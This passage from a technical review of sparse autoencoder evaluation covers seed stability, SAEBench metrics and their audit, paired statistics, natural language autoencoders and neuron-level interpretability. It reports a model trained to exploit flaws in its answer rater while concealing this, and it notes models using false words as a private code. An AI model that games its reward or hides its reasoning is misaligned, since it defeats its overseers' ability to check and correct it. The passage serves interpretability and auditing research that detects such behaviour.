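The general latent split at the middle size and returned at the largest, but $k$ also rose from 32 in the smaller SAEs to 128 in the largest. When Peng and colleagues used $k = 128$ at every size, the dip at the middle size disappeared, so they attribute the splitting mainly to too few active latents. This agrees with the lower absorption found at higher L0. However, a higher $k$ also made latents less likely to recur between seeds in Gerasimov and colleagues' tests.

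The theory does not rule out absorption in general, because its proof for nested features assumes that the specific feature can be stronger than the general one. When it is, absorption would require a negative activation, which an SAE cannot produce. In the ten-input example, both features always have a strength of 1, so the proof does not apply and Dictionary B works perfectly.

### How much the embedding models explain

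The use of embedding models may explain some of the difference from Paulo and Belrose's results. An embedding summarises a whole text, whereas a residual-stream activation also carries information about one token and what follows it. Many unstable latents in GPT-2 responded to fragments of words, which probably matter less in an embedding. Peng and colleagues propose testing residual streams next.

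However, these results disagree less than they first appear to. The 70% figure covers only the latents of a small SAE, which should represent common features, and each was matched against a larger dictionary. Paulo and Belrose included every latent of two wide SAEs and required the encoders to match too. Peng and colleagues' comparisons of SAEs of equal width gave 26 to 59%, a range that includes Paulo and Belrose's 30% and 42%, although the training data also differed. Gerasimov and colleagues' average of 0.75, however, came from a residual stream. Much of the apparent disagreement therefore comes from which latents the researchers compared. A test on residual streams with the same widths and matching rule would show how much disagreement remains.

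### Artefacts that recur

A recurring latent need not correspond to a feature that the model uses. Principal components are the same every time they are computed on the same data, whether or not they are meaningful. An SAE's loss can also favour the same error in every run, such as absorption or, with too few active latents, directions that mix features. New seeds will not reveal such errors, but changing the L0, the width or the SAE design might, because an artefact of one setting should change when that setting does.

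A control on an untrained model can show whether recurrence comes from the training data and the SAE alone. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, and the share of stable latents collapsed, although automated interpretation scores could still be high. Recurrence in the trained model therefore depends on something the model learned.

A latent that does not recur may still be correct. In one of Song and colleagues' synthetic tests, SAEs with 160 latents for 80 features had an MCC of 0.95 with the true features but only 0.77 with each other, because the spare latents were used differently in each run.

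When a conclusion depends on a latent, the evaluator can also compare the effects of matched latents on the model's output. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) removes each of two matched latents and checks whether the output changes in the same way. In the vision model DINOv2, more pairs passed this test at layer 11 than at layer 6. The paper recommends reporting the share of pairs that pass alongside the share with high cosine similarity, since two latents can point in similar directions without having the same effect.

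## Comparing autoencoders on tasks and telling a difference from noise

Checking one latent rarely settles which of two SAEs to use, so researchers also compare whole SAEs on tasks. Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct activations slightly worse than TopK SAEs but did best on five of the eight metrics in SAEBench. A later audit found two of those five unreliable. It also found that only seven of 34 scores could distinguish SAEs that differed in a single training setting, and that reconstruction error was the most stable score.

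### Eight metrics and 200 SAEs

SAEBench, by Karvonen and colleagues, has eight metrics. Five are loss recovered, automated interpretation, probing with a few latents, absorption, and RAVEL, the editing test that tries to make the model place Paris in Japan. The other three change or remove latents and measure what the model or a classifier can no longer do.

To test unlearning, the evaluator looks for latents that fire often on biology texts but rarely on general ones, and sets them to negative values whenever they fire. With a good SAE, this lowers the model's accuracy on questions about dangerous biology without affecting its accuracy on other subjects.

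Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier trained on biased data, such as biographies in which every professor is male and every nurse is female. The evaluator zeroes the latents most closely related to gender and measures how accurately the classifier recognises professions in balanced data. If accuracy rises from 0.60 to 0.74, and a classifier trained without the bias reaches 0.95, the score is $(0.74-0.60)/(0.95-0.60) = 0.40$.

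Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) uses a separate classifier for each of several classes. The evaluator removes the latents that matter most for one class. If accuracy falls by 0.12 for that class and by an average of 0.02 for the others, the score is 0.10.

Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order. Among the Gemma SAEs with about 65,000 latents, Matryoshka did best on absorption, RAVEL, probing, SCR and TPP at L0 values between 40 and 200, while TopK and BatchTopK scored better on loss recovered. As width increased, SCR scores fell for most designs but generally rose for Matryoshka, which the researchers attribute to less feature splitting.

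Matryoshka was often no better than other designs above an L0 of 200, and its lead on SCR did not appear in Pythia-160M. No single sparsity level was best for every task. A low L0 often made latents easier to interpret, while a high L0 improved reconstruction and RAVEL scores and reduced absorption. Karvonen and colleagues suggest an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise, but advise against combining the metrics into one score because any choice of weights would be arbitrary.

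The quality of training can also change a ranking. In the first release of SAEBench, from December 2024, ReLU SAEs had relatively little absorption. After the team improved the training, ReLU SAEs had the most. Karvonen and colleagues think the earlier result came from a large number of dead latents.

### How much a score changes by chance

In May 2026, David Chanin published an audit of SAEBench, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* The audit covers automated interpretation, RAVEL, SCR, TPP and two versions of probing. The newer probing version, sae-probes, uses 113 datasets instead of five and sets the probe's regularisation strength by cross-validation.

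For his first test, Chanin ran each evaluation five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE, changing only the random seed. Any variation therefore came from the evaluation itself. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the five scores, the difference between two SAEs evaluated once each has to exceed

$$|\Delta|^* = t_{0.025,\,4}\; s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s$$

to be reliable at the 95% level. The factor $\sqrt{2}$ is there because both scores vary. The multiplier $t$ is 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96 because five runs give only a rough estimate of $s$.

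| Score | Mean | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| RAVEL, combined | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, change in the targeted fact | 0.676 | 0.075 |
| sae-probes, five latents | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Original probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.083 |

On TPP with 50 latents, an SAE would have to score almost twice as high as this one before a single run could show that it was better. RAVEL's combined score is the average of two parts, the change in the targeted fact and the preservation of other facts. Each part varies by almost 0.02 between runs, but the average varies by only 0.001, so a run that does better on one part must do worse on the other. Someone who cares only about changing the targeted fact needs the much larger threshold for that part.

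The threshold for automated interpretation applies to an average over 1,000 latents. Van der Ben and colleagues found that scores for individual latents can be far less stable.

Averaging several runs for each SAE lowers the threshold. For $S$ runs per SAE, Chanin gives the formula $t_{0.025,\,2S-2}\; s\sqrt{2/S}$, which is about $2.3s$ for three runs and $1.5s$ for five. The paper prints these values as $1.6s$ and $1.0s$, which are too low. $s$ also differed by up to a factor of about two across the four SAEs he tested, so an evaluator should ideally measure it on the SAEs being compared.

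### Whether a score follows the true features

A stable score can still measure the wrong thing. For his second test, Chanin trained 35 SAEs of five designs on SynthSAEBench and created synthetic versions of probing, SCR and TPP. He then calculated the rank correlation between each score and MCC, the average cosine similarity between latents and their matched features. Automated interpretation and RAVEL need real language, so he could not test them this way.

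Probing with 16 latents tracked MCC reasonably well, with a correlation of 0.49 for single features and 0.87 for combinations of two or three. However, detecting single features was too easy a task to separate good SAEs from mediocre ones. Almost every SAE did it with an accuracy above 0.99, although MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

TPP's correlation with MCC was −0.03 at its standard setting, which removes ten latents. The correlation was 0.42 when the test used features too rare for the SAEs to be expected to learn.

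When ten latents were removed, SCR had a correlation of 0.65, but when 500 were removed, it was −0.64. Even with ten removed, a perfect dictionary scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs, possibly because it has only one latent for the unwanted feature, so the other nine latents removed must represent something else. On three variants of the synthetic data, SCR's correlation ranged from −0.10 to 0.90, though each variant had only five trained SAEs.

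Chanin also shuffled the decoder directions of a Gemma Scope SAE, so that each latent added another latent's direction. The scores for probing and automated interpretation stayed the same, because neither uses the decoder, but the RAVEL score fell from 0.70 to 0.29. An evaluator who intends to edit or steer a model therefore needs at least one test that uses the decoder.

### Whether a score separates similar SAEs

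The third test followed scores during training. Chanin trained BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, each at two sparsities, on 1.5 billion tokens and evaluated them at 28 checkpoints. With 500 latents removed, SCR and TPP scores fell as training went on. With ten removed, SCR still fell for both BatchTopK SAEs. Taken at face value, these scores would mean that training makes an SAE worse. Chanin recommends against both metrics because of this decline and their poor match with known features.

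He then made the comparison harder by training four Matryoshka variants that differed only in how many nested sizes the loss used at each step, with three training runs per variant. He divided the variation in each of 34 scores into differences between variants, between runs of the same variant, and between checkpoints of the same run. In simulations of pure noise, differences between variants made up more than 20% of the total variation less than once in a thousand trials.

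Only seven scores passed that threshold: mean squared error, explained variance, cosine similarity between activation and reconstruction, the share of live latents, sae-probes with one and with five latents, and RAVEL's combined score. The first three all measure reconstruction, so the seven scores provide fewer than seven independent comparisons. Automated interpretation reached 16%. With the original one-latent probing, a different variant scored best in each of the three training runs.

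The four variants ranked in the same order by reconstruction error in all three runs. In the first comparison, mean squared error varied 14 times as much between SAEs as between checkpoints, compared with about six times for sae-probes and 1.8 times for automated interpretation. Reconstruction error is therefore good for noticing that a training run has gone wrong or that a small change has had some effect.

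The effect is not necessarily an improvement. Reconstruction was best for the variant with one nested size and worst for the one with four. A loss that puts more weight on the smaller dictionaries puts less on the full one, so the design would probably produce this order whether or not the latents improved. On sae-probes with five latents, the variant with two nested sizes scored best in every run.

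The audit also weakens SAEBench's evidence for Matryoshka SAEs, since two of their five wins were on SCR and TPP. Their wins on absorption, RAVEL and probing remain, although Chanin did not audit the absorption metric.

### A comparison with the thresholds applied

Suppose an evaluator runs five tests once each on two SAEs and gets these results.

| Score | SAE A | SAE B | Difference | Smallest reliable difference |
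|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretation | 0.840 | 0.852 | +0.012 | 0.016 |
| Original probing, one latent | 0.720 | 0.745 | +0.025 | 0.035 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.150 | +0.056 | 0.083 |
| sae-probes, five latents | 0.800 | 0.812 | +0.012 | 0.008 |
| RAVEL, combined | 0.706 | 0.700 | −0.006 | 0.004 |

B is ahead on four of the five scores, but only its lead on sae-probes is reliable. A's lead on RAVEL is also reliable, although it is the smallest difference in the table. The largest difference, on TPP, could easily be noise. So B is probably better for detecting concepts with a few latents, and A is probably slightly better for editing facts.

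Running automated interpretation three times on each SAE would lower its threshold for a reliable difference to about 0.009, so a difference of 0.012 would count as reliable. Testing more metrics makes false positives more likely. If the two SAEs were equally good and the five tests were independent, at least one test would show a "reliable" difference 23% of the time.

These thresholds apply to two particular SAEs, not to the designs behind them. Among the four Matryoshka variants, differences between training runs accounted for 26% of the variation in RAVEL scores, and differences between variants for 25%. An evaluator has to train each design several times before claiming that one is better.

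### Comparing two SAEs on the same examples

Both SAEs can process the same inputs, which allows a more precise comparison than two separate averages. Let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be the two SAEs' scores on example $i$, such as the reconstruction error or whether the right latent fired. The evaluator calculates the difference $d_i = b_i - a_i$ for each example and then averages the differences. If both scores have standard deviation $\sigma$ and their correlation is $r$, the standard deviation of the differences is

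$$\text{sd}(d) = \sigma\sqrt{2(1-r)} .$$

With $\sigma = 0.3$ and $r = 0.9$, this is 0.13. If each SAE had its own unrelated examples, it would be 0.42, and getting the same precision as with shared examples would take ten times as many examples. A high correlation is realistic for reconstruction error, because Engels and colleagues found that wider SAEs mostly fail on the same tokens as narrower ones.

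*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) uses paired differences to compare two versions of a tool that describes activations in words. For each task, it plots the difference for every training seed, along with a 95% interval from resampling the test items. The plots show how much the result depends on the seed and how much it depends on the items.

Tokens from the same document are not independent, and treating them as independent makes a confidence interval too narrow. Suppose a recall test uses ten documents, each with 20 tokens that have the feature. B's latent fires on 24 tokens where A's does not, and A's fires on four where B's does not, so B's recall is 0.10 higher. If all 200 tokens were independent, the 95% interval for this difference would be 0.05 to 0.15.

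Now suppose the difference in recall is 0.80 in one document, 0.10 in another, 0.05 in three, −0.05 in one and zero in the other four. The average is still 0.10, but an interval calculated from the ten document averages runs from −0.08 to 0.28. Most of B's advantage comes from one document, so the test does not show that B would do better on new documents.

For documents of unequal length, or for scores such as F1, the evaluator can use a bootstrap. The evaluator draws whole documents at random with replacement, keeps all their tokens, recalculates the difference, and repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. Bootstrap intervals tend to be too narrow with as few as ten documents, so adding documents helps more than taking more tokens from each.

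An average over latents needs a similar check. Suppose every latent in SAE A has a recall of 0.80, while 90% of those in SAE B have a recall of 0.90 and the rest have 0.10. B has the higher average, at 0.82, but its worst tenth of latents average 0.10, compared with 0.80 in A. Reporting the average for the worst tenth next to the overall average would show anyone planning to rely on a particular latent in B that its recall may be low.

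The worst-scoring tenth of latents will look bad partly by chance. If every latent had a true recall of 0.80 and the evaluator tested each on ten texts, the lowest-scoring tenth would average about 0.56. The evaluator can avoid this bias by selecting the worst latents on one half of the texts and measuring them on the other half. Latents in different SAEs have no natural one-to-one match, so it is best to start from a list of labelled features and find the best latent for each feature in both SAEs, again using separate texts for the selection.

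### Matching the check to the use

Which differences matter depends on what the SAE is for. Similarly, Karvonen and colleagues say that in probing, one latent per concept is ideal for a human reader, but describing how the model represents the concept may require several.

For monitoring, recall matters most. If a latent is meant to raise an alarm whenever a model writes about breaking into computers, each miss is an event that nobody reviews. The evaluator should measure recall on documents from the setting where the monitor will run, including unusual cases, and check whether absorbing latents fired on the documents it missed. The false-alarm rate determines how many alarms people have to read, and when a feature is rare, most alarms can be false even if that rate is low.

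To trace how a model reached a particular answer, the evaluator needs each latent's causal effect on that answer. A latent's recall on other texts is less important, and its average effect can be misleading. The trace should also include the SAE's reconstruction error. If removing the active latents lowers the answer's log-probability by 0.5 and removing the error vector lowers it by 1.5, most of the effect comes from the part of the activation that the SAE does not describe. An explanation in terms of latents would then be incomplete, even if every latent had a clear meaning.

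Someone exploring a large collection of texts mainly needs precision, because they will read the texts the latent fires on and draw conclusions from them. Low recall is acceptable if the goal is only to discover that a feature is present in the data, but recall matters for estimating how common the feature is. If a latent fires on 1,000 texts with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.5, the feature is present in about $1{,}000 \times 0.9 / 0.5 = 1{,}800$ texts.

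### Simpler methods as a baseline

An SAE can beat every other SAE on a task and still do worse than a method that doesn't use one. Chanin cites three such results from 2025. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues found that probes on SAE latents did worse than ordinary logistic regression on activations, even when data was scarce, labels were noisy or the test data differed from the training data. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues found that steering models with SAEs worked less well than prompting or adding the difference between average activations with and without a concept. Google DeepMind reported negative results on a safety-related probing task and reduced its work on SAEs.

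SAEBench has the same problem on several tasks. A supervised method scored 0.87 on RAVEL, compared with 0.71 for the Gemma Scope SAE in Chanin's audit. SAEs do beat one simple alternative, probing a few individual entries of the activation vector.

These comparisons matter most for monitoring and steering, where someone has already chosen a concept and can label examples of it. An SAE should then outperform a linear probe, which is the natural baseline. A probe cannot replace an SAE when nobody knows which concept to look for, and the stronger argument for SAEs is that they can find unexpected concepts. That ability needs a separate test, and newer methods now compete with SAEs at finding such concepts.

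### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) replaces the list of latents with a paragraph of text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. The first writes a description of an activation, and the second reconstructs the activation from that description. Both are trained to minimise the average squared error of the reconstruction, so the training objective has no term for whether the text is true. The NLAs explained 60 to 80% of the variance in the activations.

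The researchers tested NLAs on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Marks and colleagues had earlier trained to exploit supposed flaws in the system that rates its answers, while hiding that it did so. Another AI system had to find the cause of the model's odd behaviour, and with an NLA it could succeed even without access to the training data. An SAE did not reliably help, because its latents represented individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not their common cause. The SAE and the NLA learned from the same general text, although the NLA had the advantage of starting as a copy of the model under investigation.

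NLAs also make false statements about the text a model is reading, at a rate that stayed roughly constant during training. Statements about the general theme were more often right than names or quotations. On average, deleting a true statement harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether an individual statement was true.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a description can identify an activation and still be wrong about what it does. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, provides evidence for this. Dingeto changed one specific claim at a time in descriptions from a public NLA for Qwen-2.5-7B and measured whether the reconstruction got worse. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the original descriptions scored 0.84, but the reconstruction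 depended on only about 2% of 1,517 claims. The true share is probably higher, because a similar test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. In a synthetic setting, Dingeto also found pairs of models that used false words as a private code.

Better reconstruction does not guarantee more useful descriptions either. Bazzani and Mossing followed NLAs for Qwen3-8B through 500 steps of training. All task scores rose during the first 100 steps. After that, the NLAs got worse at revealing when a book was written and how the model solved a mathematics problem, while reconstruction continued to improve. Rewarding true claims and penalising false ones in a short final phase made the descriptions more accurate, but doing so throughout training made them vague.

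Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, change the objective to model the whole range of activations that would fit a description, because two descriptions can lead to the same best guess but allow very different alternatives. In three model families, this limited the growth of false claims while keeping the descriptions as useful as before.

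An evaluator can check an NLA much like an SAE, by counting how many claims in each description are true and how many known facts it leaves out. NLAs are also limited by the compute they need. An NLA generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so covering a 10,000-token text takes five million tokens. An SAE needs little enough compute to run on every token in the text.

### Single neurons

Other researchers have gone back to analyzing the model's own neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons in a model's feedforward layers are as sparse a basis as SAE latents, and used the neurons to trace computations. Neurons need no extra training, so they have no reconstruction error and do not change with an SAE's random seed.

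*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a recent open model. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass through the model raised its loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had either a single role or one clearly dominant role. Given a written description of a neuron, a language model could tell texts that activate it from random texts with 95% accuracy. When the team removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description, this undid 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair.

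The 95% figure has the same weakness as automated interpretation scores for SAEs, because random texts rarely contain near misses. The results are also best for strong activations, which matter most to the model and are easiest to describe. A neuron with one main role may have a second that appears only in rare contexts, and an evaluator would find it only by testing the neuron on those contexts.
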